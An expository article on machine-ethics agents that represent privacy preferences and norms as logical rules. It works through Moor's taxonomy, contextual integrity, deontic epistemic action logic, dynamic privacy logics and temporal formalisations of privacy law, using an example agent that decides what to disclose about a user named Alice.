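# Explicit ethical agents that follow privacy rules written in logic

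## Explicit ethical agents, privacy rules and the logic they need

An explicit ethical agent is a computer system that stores ethical requirements as statements and reasons from them when it chooses what to do. The idea belongs to machine ethics, the field concerned with how machines ought to behave towards people. Researchers often test it on privacy because people's wishes about their own data, like many laws and customs about personal information, tend to have a regular form (this party may have this item, on this condition). This makes them easier to write down for a machine than a requirement such as kindness. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics* give "modeling privacy preferences as logic-based rules" as an example of an explicit ethical agent.

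Suppose Alice has a software agent that handles her bookings and correspondence. The agent holds her phone number, home address and a medical diagnosis. A restaurant, a clinic and her employer each ask it for information about her, and it has to decide what to send.

### Moor's four kinds of agent

The term "explicit ethical agent" comes from the philosopher James Moor, who distinguished four kinds of ethical agent in 2006. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) illustrates them with examples. An ethical-impact agent is any agent whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, such as a computerised watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually about safety or security, built into its design. A cash machine, for example, checks that funds are available and limits daily withdrawals, but it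 has no representation of honesty. An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out a resolution when principles conflict. Moor had to take his example of this kind from fiction, using Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, and the standard example is a normal adult human.

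In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), the roboticist Alan Winfield thought the step from ethical-impact agents to implicit ethical agents was fairly small, the step to explicit agents was much harder, and a "huge gulf" separated explicit agents from full ethical agents. He said researchers had so far demonstrated a handful of explicit agents, all proofs of concept and only minimally ethical.

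For privacy, the important distinction is between implicit and explicit agents, which can produce the same behaviour in different ways. Suppose Alice's agent must never send her diagnosis to her employer. A programmer can ensure this with an implicit agent that has functions for sending a phone number and an address but none for sending medical data, so it cannot fulfil the employer's request. Another programmer can build an explicit agent that has a general function for sending any item to anyone, and that also stores the statement that health data must not go to Alice's employer. When the employer requests the diagnosis, this agent compares the request with the statement, derives that the transfer is forbidden, and refuses.

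If Alice wants her clinic to have the diagnosis, the implicit agent needs new code, while the explicit agent needs one more statement. The explicit agent can also cite the statement behind a refusal, which is part of what Moor meant by acting from ethics and not merely according to it. But it can also fail by reasoning from bad data. If its records wrongly list the employer as a clinic, it may release the diagnosis, whereas no false record could make the implicit agent do so. Moor allowed that the distinction is sometimes a matter of degree, and a program with a single on-off setting for medical data probably falls in between.

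In *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) want to draw a sharper line between the two. They accept that an agent that cannot violate an expectation meets it implicitly. But they reject looking for the difference inside the machine, because artificial agents are often too complex and opaque to inspect. Their own test takes the position of an outside observer and sets two conditions for explicit agency. The best available theory of the agent's behaviour must identify some of its options as the ethical ones, and nobody must be able to guarantee that the agent will always choose one of those. A machine therefore counts as implicit if someone can prove in advance that it will behave well, however many rules it contains.

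By that standard, Alice's rule-based agent would also be implicit, at least wherever its rules and records make every refusal predictable. This is an odd result for privacy, because Alice would want exactly that kind of guarantee about the diagnosis. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues, however, were concerned with legal liability. If a toaster electrocutes someone, it is defective and product liability applies, but the same law fits badly when a machine has itself decided how to apply an open-ended norm. Moor's criterion, whether the agent represents the requirement and reasons from it, is more useful for designing privacy agents. People remain responsible in any case. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) argues from Moor's classification that an explicit agent does not set its own criteria of right and wrong, so the developer or deployer has to ensure that its reasoning is ethical and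 needs some means of verifying it. Whether such rule-following counts as ethical judgement is a separate dispute.

### Norms, preferences and two ideas of privacy

Alice's agent could be following a privacy preference or a privacy norm. A preference is what one person wants done with information about them, such as Alice's wish that the restaurant not have her address. A norm is a shared or legal standard for which transfers of information are appropriate, and it applies whether or not Alice has thought about it. Helen Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, prefers "norm" to "rule" because many of these standards are unwritten, emerge from custom without any authority behind them, and vary between cultures and over time.

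Norms and preferences usually agree. Health-care norms keep patient information away from prospective employers, and most patients would ask for the same. But the two sometimes conflict. Nissenbaum accepts that a patient's preference may have to yield when public health officials need data to contain a disease. She also cites a rule from HIPAA, the American law on health information, under which patients need their psychiatrist's prior approval to see their own psychotherapy notes. An agent therefore needs a record of who may change each requirement. Alice can withdraw a preference but cannot repeal a norm, and an agent that keeps both in one unlabelled list cannot tell which entries she may delete.

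Researchers in this area draw on two theories of privacy, and the older one centres on preferences. In 1967 the American legal scholar Alan Westin defined privacy as the claim of individuals, groups and institutions to determine "when, how, and to what extent information about them is communicated to others". Lawyers commonly shorten this to control over personal information, but *Re-reading Westin* (Austin, 2019) shows how much that leaves out. Westin also described privacy as a voluntary and temporary withdrawal from society, into solitude, intimacy, anonymity or reserve, and as a balance between withdrawal and disclosure that each person keeps adjusting. Austin worries that treating privacy as control relies entirely on consent, when every choice on offer may be a poor one. She compares this to arguing about nutritional labels in a neighbourhood where no shop sells fresh food. An agent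 that follows its user's preferences exactly has the same weakness.

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity begins with the information flow, the transfer of information about a subject from a sender to a recipient. Privacy is intact when flows conform to the legitimate norms of their social context, such as health care, education or the workplace. Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2026), in *Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It*, arrange the main positions on privacy by strength. The nineteenth-century right "to be let alone" amounts to no access at all. Westin's idea relaxes this to no access without permission, and Nissenbaum's adds that the permission holds only in a particular context and for a particular aim. For example, someone may happily state their HIV status in a dating app without agreeing that an insurer or a hiring agent should have it.

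This arrangement shows why context matters, but it makes contextual integrity look more like a refinement of control than it is. In Nissenbaum's account, the subject's permission is only one of many conditions that can make a flow of information appropriate. For example, American citizens have to report their earnings to the tax authority whether or not they agree to it, and she does not think this sacrifices their privacy.

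A norm in this theory has five parameters: subject, sender, recipient, information type and transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information is passed on. Nissenbaum (2013) writes the norm as a sentence with blanks, and for one of Alice's cases it would read: a diagnosis (information type) about Alice (subject) passes from her agent (sender) to the clinic (recipient) in confidence (transmission principle). Senders and recipients are defined by their social roles, so a doctor at the clinic who asked for the diagnosis as a prospective landlord would be a different recipient. Consent is the most familiar transmission principle, and it may have to come from a parent or guardian instead of the subject. Other principles include notice, purchase, legal requirement, a judge's warrant and reciprocity.

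Nissenbaum insists that a description of a flow is incomplete until all five parameters have values. In her example, a video camera in a public street changes the transmission principle from reciprocal to one-way observation, because the people it films can see passers-by but not whoever watches the recording. This is so even though, as the camera's defenders may argue, any passer-by could see the same people. She also cites two large survey experiments, run with Kirsten Martin, which supported the view that people interpret a data practice differently when its description leaves parameters out. A designer can sometimes fix a parameter in advance. In a hospital's record system, for instance, the designer can usually assume that the subject is the patient.

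Five parameters may still be too few. The computer scientist Anupam Datta, who worked with Nissenbaum on formalising the theory, urged her to add how the recipient uses the information, and by 2019 she was increasingly persuaded. Westin's restatement in *Social and Political Dimensions of Privacy* (Westin, 2003) also covers how others will use information, as well as who obtains it and when.

### Alice's wishes as rules

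To apply such requirements a program needs them in an exact notation. The simplest element is a fact, a statement about named things. Alice's agent might hold these:

```
restaurant(bistro)
clinic(northside)
employer(acme, alice)
booked(alice, bistro)
health(diagnosis)
```

The third line means that Acme is Alice's employer, and the last means that a diagnosis is health data. Capital letters mark variables, which can stand for anything. An if-then rule has its conclusion on the left of an arrow and its conditions on the right, and the conclusion holds whenever all the conditions do. A single rule with a variable can cover many cases. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) contains a rule that forbids a disclosure if some person x has a privacy concern and considers the information sensitive. The paper applies it to an agent that knows something private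 about one person and is now talking to another, perhaps that person's partner. The rule has one instance for each of the two people, but only the instance for the person whose secret it is is used in the decision.

Privacy rules also need a way to mark acts as required, allowed or ruled out. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, supplies three operators. For an act *a*, O *a* means that *a* is obligatory, P *a* that it is permitted and F *a* that it is forbidden. One of them is enough to define the others:

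- F *a* = O not-*a* (to forbid an act is to oblige someone not to do it)
- P *a* = not O not-*a* (an act is permitted if there is no obligation to refrain from it)

Markovich and colleagues use this definition of permission, which logicians call weak permission because it requires only the absence of a prohibition. They also make the standard assumption that whatever is obligatory is permitted.

Let send(S, R, Q, T) stand for the act in which sender S gives recipient R information of type T about subject Q. Two of Alice's wishes are that a restaurant where she has booked a table may have her phone number, and that her employer must get nothing about her health:

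```
Rule 1:  P send(agent, R, alice, phone)  ←  restaurant(R), booked(alice, R)
Rule 2:  F send(agent, R, alice, T)      ←  employer(R, alice), health(T)
```

Four of Nissenbaum's parameters are the four arguments of "send". The fifth, the transmission principle, is written as a condition, like the booking in Rule 1. Rule 2 has no such condition, so it forbids the transfer under any transmission principle. Conditions about the past or future, such as a promise to notify Alice later, need temporal logic, which computer scientists have also used to formalize contextual integrity.

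Working systems use similar notations. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) built a dialogue agent that checks a person's stated wishes before it carries out a plan. In their running example, Karli lets the agent tell her husband about her prescriptions. The agent stores this permission as a context (the recipient is Karli's husband), a behaviour (the agent reveals one of Karli's prescriptions to him) and an evaluation (optional, meaning neither obligatory nor forbidden).

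Suppose now that Acme's personnel office asks for Alice's diagnosis. The agent looks for a rule whose conclusion matches send(agent, acme, alice, diagnosis). Rule 2 matches if R stands for acme and T for diagnosis. The rest is substitution:

```
1.  employer(acme, alice)                       stored fact
2.  health(diagnosis)                           stored fact
3.  F send(agent, acme, alice, diagnosis)
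      ←  employer(acme, alice), health(diagnosis)    Rule 2, R = acme, T = diagnosis
4.  F send(agent, acme, alice, diagnosis)       from 1, 2 and 3
```

The agent refuses, and it can show Alice the rule and the two facts that led to the refusal. The rules and facts entail line 4, meaning that if they are all true, line 4 must be true as well. The symbol for a derivation like this one is ⊢. "policy ⊢ F *a*" means that a prohibition on *a* can be derived from the policy (the whole set of rules) together with the stored facts, and ⊬ means that no derivation exists.

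### Forbidden, or not shown to be permitted

Three recipients and three items make nine possible requests. Alice's two rules settle two of them.

| | Restaurant | Clinic | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | permitted (Rule 1) | no rule applies | no rule applies |
| Home address | no rule applies | no rule applies | no rule applies |
| Diagnosis | no rule applies | no rule applies | forbidden (Rule 2) |

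Under the definition of P given above, every act is either forbidden or permitted, but a program may be unable to derive which. When Acme asks for Alice's home address, her policy entails neither F nor P, and "policy ⊬ P *a*" is a much weaker statement than "policy ⊢ F *a*". The agent must still act, so it needs a default. Under default-deny it blocks every transfer for which it cannot derive a permission, and under default-allow it blocks only those for which it can derive a prohibition. Olson and colleagues call these assumptions Prohibitive Closure and Permissive Closure, respectively. They recommend the prohibitive assumption for sensitive acts such as sharing a user's information, and the permissive one for simple acts such as walking or sitting. Both assumptions rely on negation as failure, in which a program treats a statement as false once its attempt to prove the statement has failed.

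With only two rules, the choice of default matters more than the rules do. Default-allow would stop one request in nine and would give the restaurant Alice's diagnosis. Default-deny would allow one request in nine and would keep the diagnosis from the clinic, which may well be treating her for it. Adding a rule that permits the clinic to receive the diagnosis fixes this. The fix is impossible in ordinary logic, where adding a premise never removes a conclusion, because the new permission has to overturn a refusal. Olson and colleagues prove that, in their system, if a person has never stated a prohibition, any permission they state makes an exception to the default.

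A refusal by default differs from a refusal by rule, even though both look the same to the restaurant or the employer. Alice has decided that Acme may not have her diagnosis but has decided nothing about her address, so an agent can reasonably ask her about the address. Asking about the diagnosis would be pointless and perhaps annoying. Olson and colleagues blur this difference somewhat, because the agent in their system concludes from a missing permission that the person believes the act is impermissible. Elsewhere they carefully separate what people say from what they believe, and call the step from one to the other an estimation. It seems safer for the agent to record that it found no permission and to attribute no belief to Alice.

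Default-deny also fits awkwardly with contextual integrity. Nissenbaum is explicit that her theory contains no presumption in favour of stopping a flow, so withholding a diagnosis from a clinic that needs it does not improve privacy. The better argument for the default is that an agent can send a wrongly withheld phone number an hour later, but nobody can take back a diagnosis that has reached an employer. This argument is weaker when delay does more harm. If the clinic is asking because Alice has just arrived there unconscious, an hour may be too long, and she cannot answer a question from her agent.

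## Rules about what others may know

Alice's two rules regulate what her agent sends, but her concern is what Acme comes to know. Acme could learn of her diagnosis from a message that never mentions it, such as a receipt from a specialist clinic. A rule that covers such a message has to refer to Acme's knowledge as well as to what is forbidden. It also has to specify who causes Acme to know, because Alice's agent is responsible for what it tells Acme but not for what Alice says herself.

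### Obligation, knowledge and action in one formula

In *Deontic logic and computer-supported computer ethics*, the philosophers van den Hoven and Lokhorst (2002) noticed that duties and permissions are combined with knowledge and action throughout computer ethics. Examples are the obligation to see to it that others know something, the permission to let someone know, the duty to prevent people from believing falsehoods and the right to remain ignorant. Under their own privacy rule, Peter may not acquire a piece of information about John without John's consent, and if he already has it, he may not process it or pass it on without that consent. To write such rules, they combined three existing logics into deontic epistemic action logic (DEAL).

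The deontic part supplies O, P and F, as above. The epistemic part, the logic of knowledge and belief, adds `K_a A`, meaning that agent *a* knows that A, and `B_a A`, meaning that *a* believes it. Unlike knowledge, a belief can be false. The logic of action adds `[a Stit: A]`, where "Stit" is short for "sees to it that". If A stands for "the light is on", then `[a Stit: A]` means that *a* switches it on. `O A` only requires that the light be on, whereas `O [a Stit: A]` requires *a* to switch it on.

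A postulate of this logic is that no agent can see to it that a different agent sees to something. If a rule required Alice's agent to see to it that the clinic sees to it that her file stays locked, the agent could never comply, so the duty has to fall on the clinic.

Wiegel, in *SophoLab*, his doctoral thesis of 2007, writes several privacy rules in DEAL. One of them, with the notation slightly tidied, is this:

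```
∀x ∀y ∀z ( (Physician(y, x) ∧ ¬Consent(x))  →  F [y Stit: K_z A(x)] )
```

It reads from left to right as follows:

- `∀x ∀y ∀z`: for every x, every y and every z,
- `Physician(y, x)`: if y is x's physician
- `∧ ¬Consent(x)`: and x has not consented,
- `→ F`: then it is forbidden
- `[y Stit:`: that y sees to it that
- `K_z A(x)]`: z knows the fact A about x.

The formula means that no physician may let anyone know a fact about a patient's health without the patient's consent. It does not refer to messages, so it applies equally to a letter, a phone call and a broad hint.

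Read literally, the formula also has two faults. The first is that `Consent(x)` specifies neither a recipient nor an item, so if Alice agreed that her physician could tell an insurer about her blood pressure, the formula would no longer forbid the physician to tell Acme her diagnosis. The second is that z can be anyone, including the patient. Another of Wiegel's formulas obliges physicians to see to it that patients know every fact about their own health, so if a patient has not consented to anything, the physician is both obliged and forbidden to tell her about her own illness. Adding the condition that z is not x removes the clash. The rule has to state this condition because a program, unlike a human reader, won't assume it.

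### Software agents for DEAL

Van den Hoven and Lokhorst wanted computers to do this reasoning because people cannot do it by hand for an organisation with hundreds of employees and thousands of clients, each with their own duties and permissions. They admitted that the available theorem provers for modal logic (the family of logics with operators such as O and K) were at an early stage and very hard to use. In 2005 they and Wiegel published a set of software agents that carry out DEAL rules. The team programmed the agents in JACK, an extension of Java for agents that have beliefs, goals and plans. A chapter of Wiegel's thesis also describes the agents.

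The idea of a sphere comes from the political philosopher Michael Walzer. He held that a society distributes different goods in different spheres, and that nobody should be able to turn dominance in one, such as politics, into dominance in another, such as trade. Wiegel applies this to information. What a patient tells a physician may not count against her when she applies for insurance, unless she explicitly agrees. This is close to Nissenbaum's idea of a context. In the software, every data item has a field that records its sphere, every request includes its intended use, and the program compares the two. If Acme asks for Alice's diagnosis in order to plan staffing, the program rejects the request because that use does not match the medical sphere. However, the check relies on the stated purpose, which Acme could misstate.

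The team considered their main contribution to be modeling information itself as an agent. Normally data are passive, and a person or department decides who sees them. In the Delft design, a program accompanies each body of information and aims to keep the data intact, give access to everyone with a right to it, and inform everyone who must be informed. Wiegel compares this to the genetic code, which contains both information and the means of copying it. He expects the rules to apply consistently, because all information follows the same template, and he expects people to have less to administer once the data are spread over many systems. He also sees a benefit in the program having no interests besides the client's privacy, unlike an insurance employee.

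The design depends on keeping the data and the program together, which Wiegel lists as an open technical challenge. If someone at Acme copies the diagnosis into a spreadsheet, the program is not copied with it. Wiegel also considers the objection that such a system is too mechanical, since people are sometimes right to withhold something or tell a white lie. He replies that ethicists have not described these subtleties precisely enough for anyone to program them, and that somewhat stricter behaviour might do more good than harm, because well-meant lies often backfire. The first reply assumes that a precise description is possible, which the objector doubts.

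Two kinds of trigger start the agents' reasoning: a request for information and a change in the data, such as a new test result or the discovery that someone holds a false belief. An obligation is a plan that runs when its trigger occurs, if it passes two tests. The relevance test checks whether the plan suits this kind of event, for example whether physicians handle requests from patients. The context test checks whether the plan applies in this instance, for example whether Dr Elby is the physician of the patient Drostel. In one of the thesis's code samples, a change in a patient's blood sugar triggers a plan that informs the patient once the value passes a threshold.

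An agent of this kind cannot decide to ignore an obligation. Wiegel concedes that this removes some of the most interesting moral questions, though it is an advantage for protecting privacy. When several plans respond to the same event, a higher-level plan chooses among them by their order, by a fixed ranking or by explicitly weighing the interests. In his example, the plan for weighing interests is empty, so the choice depends on order and ranking.

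### The life-insurance test

The team tried the agents on an application for life insurance. A client fills in a form with three parts: personal details, the product she wants and her medical history. The first two parts go to an administrative employee. The medical part goes to a medical underwriter, who may consult a physician employed by the insurer. If the insurer needs more information and the client consents in writing, the insurer's physician can ask the client's own (attending) physician a specific question. The attending physician must tell the truth and also protect the patient's privacy. The client expects the company to use her information only to decide on her application or, in anonymised form, to make policy.

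A role-rights matrix lists who may or must do what with the medical data:

| | Provide data | Consent or delegate | Use data | Must tell the truth | Must protect patient privacy | Decide on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Administrative staff | no | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Medical underwriter | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Insurer's physician | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
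| Attending physician | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

The matrix separates powers. The administrative staff decide on the application without using the medical data, and the underwriter uses the data without deciding.

Wiegel lists five situations in which something can go wrong:

1. The insurer asks the attending physician about matters that the consent does not cover.
2. The attending physician notices that the client has lied about some other matter.
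3. The insurer, or one of its employees, sells data to a pharmaceutical firm for marketing.
4. The client puts the medical form in the wrong envelope, and it reaches the administrative employee.
5. Marketers ask for information about policyholders in order to make policy.

The matrix has a gap in the case of the misdirected envelope. The administrative employee has no right to use the medical form but also has no duty to protect the client's privacy, so nothing in the matrix requires the employee to keep quiet about it. When the attending physician notices a lie, two duties in the same row conflict.

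In the experiments, the agents requested information, granted or refused access, informed one another of changes, and updated their records. Wiegel concludes that executable code can capture all the moral concepts relevant to such exchanges. But he reports findings only for the system as a whole and does not say what the agents did in each of the five situations, such as whether the attending physician's agent exposed the lie.

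The findings he does report are mostly about complexity. Individual plans were simple, and their context tests usually had one to four variables, but the plans triggered one another in long chains, and the team found it hard to keep an overview even with software to help. Adding agents became fairly easy once the basic mechanisms were in place. Modelling information as an agent gave more control over where it went, but required more messages and longer processing times. Programming the two triggers also revealed a moral difference. Someone who requests information knows that it exists, whereas a person affected by a change in data may not, and so depends much more on others to fulfil their duty to inform.

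To track the flow of information, the team devised "moral Chinese walls", boundaries between spheres that information should not cross. If a named client's details turned up in the policy-making department, the designers would know that the rights and duties they had specified were not working as intended. A visual display of these walls was still a prototype outside the experimental system.

This is evidence that the concepts can be programmed. Wiegel did not compare the resulting agents with ordinary access controls, so his work does not show whether they protect privacy better. He calls the findings neither final nor conclusive.

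He is blunter in the list of propositions at the front of the thesis, which Dutch doctoral candidates must be prepared to defend. In the third he rates combined modal logics highly for describing how an agent ought to behave, but considers them "of little use" for building one that does. The chapter on the privacy agents nevertheless concludes that implementing DEAL is possible. The code suggests that both can be true because the team replaced the logical operators with simpler programming constructs. JACK has no operator for obligation, so they implemented O as a plan with two yes-or-no tests. They left out the difference between knowing and believing, so a single store of records serves for both K and B. To see to it that someone knows something, an agent sends a message. The logic was useful as a specification, but none of the described agents derives a DEAL formula from others.

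This also makes it doubtful that they are explicit ethical agents in Moor's sense. An obligation that exists only as a plan that runs whenever its conditions hold resembles the cash machine's withdrawal limit. Wiegel, whose examination committee included Moor, wrote that nobody had yet built a complete explicit ethical agent, though he saw no fundamental barrier to building one.

### From permitted knowledge to permitted messages

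The Delft agents still need someone to decide, message by message, what each role may pass on. In *A Dynamic Logic for Privacy Compliance*, Aucher, Boella and van der Torre (2011) instead use a policy that states only what the recipient may know, and a program works out from this which messages the sender may send. A filter that checks messages against a list is easier to build, but its author has to foresee every message that might reveal a secret. They give the example of a query for everyone born in Amsterdam on 11 September 1986 who drives a blue Mercedes and married a person from Paris on 9 November 2009, which may identify one person even though it doesn't ask for a name.

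In their notation *s* is the sender and *r* the recipient. `P_s K_r a` means that the sender is permitted to let the recipient know *a*, and `¬P_s K_r a` that this is not permitted. The French computer scientists Frédéric Cuppens and Robert Demolombe had written policies of this kind in the 1990s, but their logic had no way to represent the sending of a message. Aucher and colleagues add one. It works in three steps:

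1. The program lists the situations that the recipient cannot rule out. The recipient knows a statement if it is true in all of them.
2. To test a message, which must be true, the program removes the situations in which it is false.
3. The program compares the recipient's resulting knowledge with the policy. The message is permitted if nothing in the policy is violated.

Before sending a message, the program works out what the recipient could infer from it. For example, if an address consists of a street, a number and a town, a rule against the recipient knowing the street also forbids sending the whole address, and no separate rule is needed. For cases the policy doesn't cover, its author can choose a restrictive reading, which forbids sending the information (default-deny), or a permissive one, which allows it (default-allow).

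### Two harmless messages about Alice

Suppose Alice lets Acme see any appointment that falls in working hours, so that her colleagues can cover for her. On Tuesday she has an appointment at the clinic, Northside. Suppose too that Northside's Tuesday session is only for people with diabetes, which is what Alice has. Her policy towards Acme has three lines:

```
P_s K_r appointment      Acme may know that Alice attends Northside's Tuesday session
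P_s K_r timetable        Acme may know that the session is only for people with diabetes
¬P_s K_r diagnosis       Acme may not know that Alice has diabetes
```

Together, the two messages imply the diagnosis, but Alice's earlier Rule 2, which forbids sending health data to an employer, would probably not stop either one. Her agent may well have filed the appointment as a calendar entry, and the timetable is not about her.

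Each of the three statements can be true or false, which gives eight combinations. One is impossible, because Alice cannot attend a session that is only for people with diabetes and not have diabetes. Acme therefore begins with seven situations that it cannot rule out:

| Alice's agent has sent | Situations Acme cannot rule out | Those in which Alice has diabetes | Does Acme know the diagnosis? |
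|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 7 | 4 | no |
| the appointment | 3 | 2 | no |
| the timetable | 3 | 2 | no |
| both | 1 | 1 | yes |

Either message is permitted on its own. Once the agent has sent one, the other becomes forbidden:

```
[Send appointment] ¬P_s (Send timetable)
[Send timetable]   ¬P_s (Send appointment)
```

Aucher and colleagues apply this pattern to a web server's records. One file matches users to code numbers and another matches code numbers to websites visited, so anyone with both can see who visited what. They point out that a policy written in terms of messages would need two rules, one for each order of sending, and would still miss other ways of learning the same information. If a parking receipt proves that Alice was at the Tuesday session, an agent that reasons about knowledge will also withhold the receipt after sending the timetable, without needing a separate rule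 about receipts.

The logic does not help the agent decide which of the two messages to withhold. If Acme asks for the timetable first, Alice can no longer tell her colleagues where she will be.

The method also assumes that the recipient learns about these matters only from the sender. If Northside publishes its timetable, Acme can complete the inference, and the agent should have withheld the appointment. On social networks, other people's posts often supply the missing fact. An agent for real use would need a record of what each recipient already knows or could easily look up, and it would often have to guess.

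Knowledge in this logic is also all or nothing, although a personnel officer could start treating Alice differently without being certain that she has diabetes. If the seven situations were equally likely, learning about the appointment alone would raise the probability of diabetes from 4/7 to 2/3, but the logic would not represent that increase.

A refusal can also reveal private information. Aucher and colleagues imagine someone asking whether a certain person is a secret agent. If the answer for everyone else is "no", then "I cannot tell you" amounts to "yes". To prevent this, a second rule forbids letting the recipient know that the first prohibition exists. Alice's agent could easily reveal her diabetes by telling Acme that it may not discuss it.

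Some policies require a message instead of forbidding it. In another example from Aucher and colleagues, the sender may not send a list of websites with risky software unless the recipient also learns of the risk. Sending the list alone breaks the policy, and the sender must then add the warning, but nothing beyond what restores compliance. The warning repairs this violation, but the approach works less well after an ordinary leak. Aucher and colleagues want their logic to cope with violations, for instance by requiring the sender to tell a recipient who has learned a secret that it is classified. But they define a message as permitted only if the situation after it is fully compliant, and no message makes the recipient forget. Once Acme knows the diagnosis, their definition therefore forbids the agent to send anything, including a notice that the information is confidential, until someone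 amends the policy.

The paper proves that its logic is sound and complete, and gives an algorithm for checking formulas in time that grows modestly with the size of the model and the policy. It presents this low complexity as a sign that the method is practical, but reports no working system. The model can also be very large, since twenty independent facts already give more than a million situations.

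### The duty to know about a leak

Combining the logics of obligation and knowledge also creates a problem that neither has alone. Suppose Alice's medical record has leaked. Most people would say that she ought to know this, and many laws require the holder of the data to tell her. Let `leak` stand for "Alice's record leaked". Standard deontic logic, combined with the principle that knowledge implies truth, gives:

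```
1.  O K_alice leak                  Alice ought to know that her record leaked
2.  K_alice leak → leak             what Alice knows is true
3.  O (K_alice leak → leak)         from 2, since every theorem is obligatory
4.  O K_alice leak → O leak         from 3, since O carries over an implication
5.  O leak                          from 1 and 4
```

The last line means that the record ought to have leaked. This is Åqvist's paradox, from a 1967 article by the Swedish philosopher Lennart Åqvist.

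Alice's policy surely also forbids leaks, so `O leak` and `O ¬leak` are both true. Standard deontic logic does not allow a statement and its negation both to be obligatory, so the policy contradicts itself. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, including a permission to send Acme the diagnosis. A rule against leaks and a rule requiring notice of them are both sensible, but together they would make the policy useless as soon as a leak occurred. DEAL uses the standard logics of obligation and knowledge, so it has the same problem if the standard axioms apply unchanged to the combined formulas. Van den Hoven and Lokhorst expected interesting interactions between the operators and called for more work on them.

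In their 2011 paper, Aucher and colleagues block the derivation with a grammatical rule that only statements about the recipient's knowledge may follow O. `O K_alice leak` is a proper formula, but `O leak` and line 3 are not, so the derivation cannot be written in their logic. They take the idea from the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, who separated circumstances, such as "the record leaked", from what he called practitions, such as "to tell Alice", and allowed only practitions as the content of an obligation.

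This grammar prevents anyone from writing that the leak ought to have happened, but the idea remains in the logic. Obligations are evaluated in terms of ideal situations, and if Alice knows about the leak in all of them, the leak has happened in all of them. The restriction would also fail in an important case if someone extended the logic from one recipient to several under the same rules. A privacy breach often consists of someone knowing something. Suppose Alice ought to know that Acme knows her diagnosis. "Acme knows her diagnosis" is a statement about knowledge, so the grammar allows it after O, and the five steps lead to the conclusion that Acme ought to know her diagnosis.

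*Privacy policies with modal logic* (Aucher, Boella and van der Torre, 2010), an earlier version of the work, handles this better. It uses two operators, K for what someone actually knows and K′ for what someone ought to know or may know. Only K′ can directly follow O. Because the two operators are independent, a duty for Alice to know about Acme's actual knowledge implies nothing about what Acme ought to know.

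In an appendix Aucher and colleagues add Castañeda's principle that a circumstance can move in and out of an obligation. "It ought to be that, if the record leaked, the clinic tells Alice" then means the same as "if the record leaked, the clinic ought to tell Alice". They state that a different theorem now follows, and a short derivation is:

```
1.  ¬leak → ¬K′_alice leak          without a leak, nobody can know of one
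2.  O (¬leak → ¬K′_alice leak)      from 1, since every theorem is obligatory
3.  ¬leak → O ¬K′_alice leak        from 2, with the circumstance moved out
4.  ¬leak → ¬O K′_alice leak        from 3, since O never covers both a thing and its negation
5.  O K′_alice leak → leak          from 4, turned round
```

If Alice ought to know that her record leaked, then it did leak. This inference is harmless and matches what people mean when they say she has a right to be told. The logic produces it by treating circumstances as fixed and comparing only ideal situations in which the same things have happened, so the only question is what to do about the leak. The clinic's duty not to leak the record still holds, as long as the policy states it as a duty about an act and not about the state of the world.

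## Rules about who may send what to whom, over time

Many privacy rules depend on the order of events. If Alice's record leaks, the clinic has to tell her afterwards, and a law may set a deadline. A bank may share a customer's data if it gave her a chance to object and she has not objected since. A hospital may list an unconscious patient in its directory, but has to let her opt out once she wakes. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006) expresses such rules in temporal logic, which can state that a condition held earlier, always holds or will hold later. Nissenbaum co-wrote the paper, and the logic covers part of her theory. It expresses norms as rules about information flows, but does not assess whether a norm is justified.

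### Agents, roles and messages

The model has five main parts, which Kafura (2009), in *Contextual Integrity*, lists in slides for a course at Virginia Tech:

- Agents are people or organisations. They have roles, such as patient or doctor, and each role belongs to one context, such as health care.
- Attributes are types of information, such as a diagnosis or an income.
- Messages contain attributes of particular subjects, such as Alice's diagnosis.
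- The knowledge state records which agent knows which attribute of which subject. When an agent receives a message, the model adds the contents to what that agent knows.
- Computation rules specify which attributes an agent can work out from others, such as a town from a full address.

A history, or trace, is a sequence of steps. Each step consists of what each agent knows, the roles each agent holds, and an action, such as one agent sending a message to another. A policy determines which possible histories comply.

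This treatment of knowledge is simpler than the one in Aucher and colleagues' logic. Given one statement about Alice's appointment and another about the clinic's timetable, their program derives from the statements' meaning that together they reveal her diagnosis. Here, someone has to foresee that combination and write a computation rule for it. The model also takes the contexts as given. Tschantz and Nissenbaum reported in *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems* (2023) that researchers still needed to work out how contexts form and what determines their purposes.

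### One permission, and every condition met

DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws*, restate the general formula of this logic. With the contents of the message written out, it is:

```
always, for all p1, p2, m, q, t:
    send(p1, p2, m) ∧ contains(m, q, t)
        →  (A1 ∨ A2 ∨ ...)  ∧  (B1 ∧ B2 ∧ ...)
```

It reads as follows:

- `always`: at every step of the history,
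- `for all p1, p2, m, q, t`: for every sender, recipient, message, subject and attribute,
- `send(p1, p2, m) ∧ contains(m, q, t)`: if p1 sends p2 a message that contains attribute t of subject q,
- `→ (A1 ∨ A2 ∨ ...)`: then at least one positive norm permits this,
- `∧ (B1 ∧ B2 ∧ ...)`: and every negative norm is satisfied.

A positive norm states that a message may go if a condition holds. A negative norm states that it may go only if a condition holds. Both have a part θ, which describes the roles and the attribute, and a part ψ, which states what must have happened before or must happen later. They differ in how they join the two parts:

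```
positive norm:  θ ∧ ψ
negative norm:  θ → ψ
```

If a message does not fit the description θ, a positive norm is false and so does not permit the message, while a negative norm is true and so does not forbid it.

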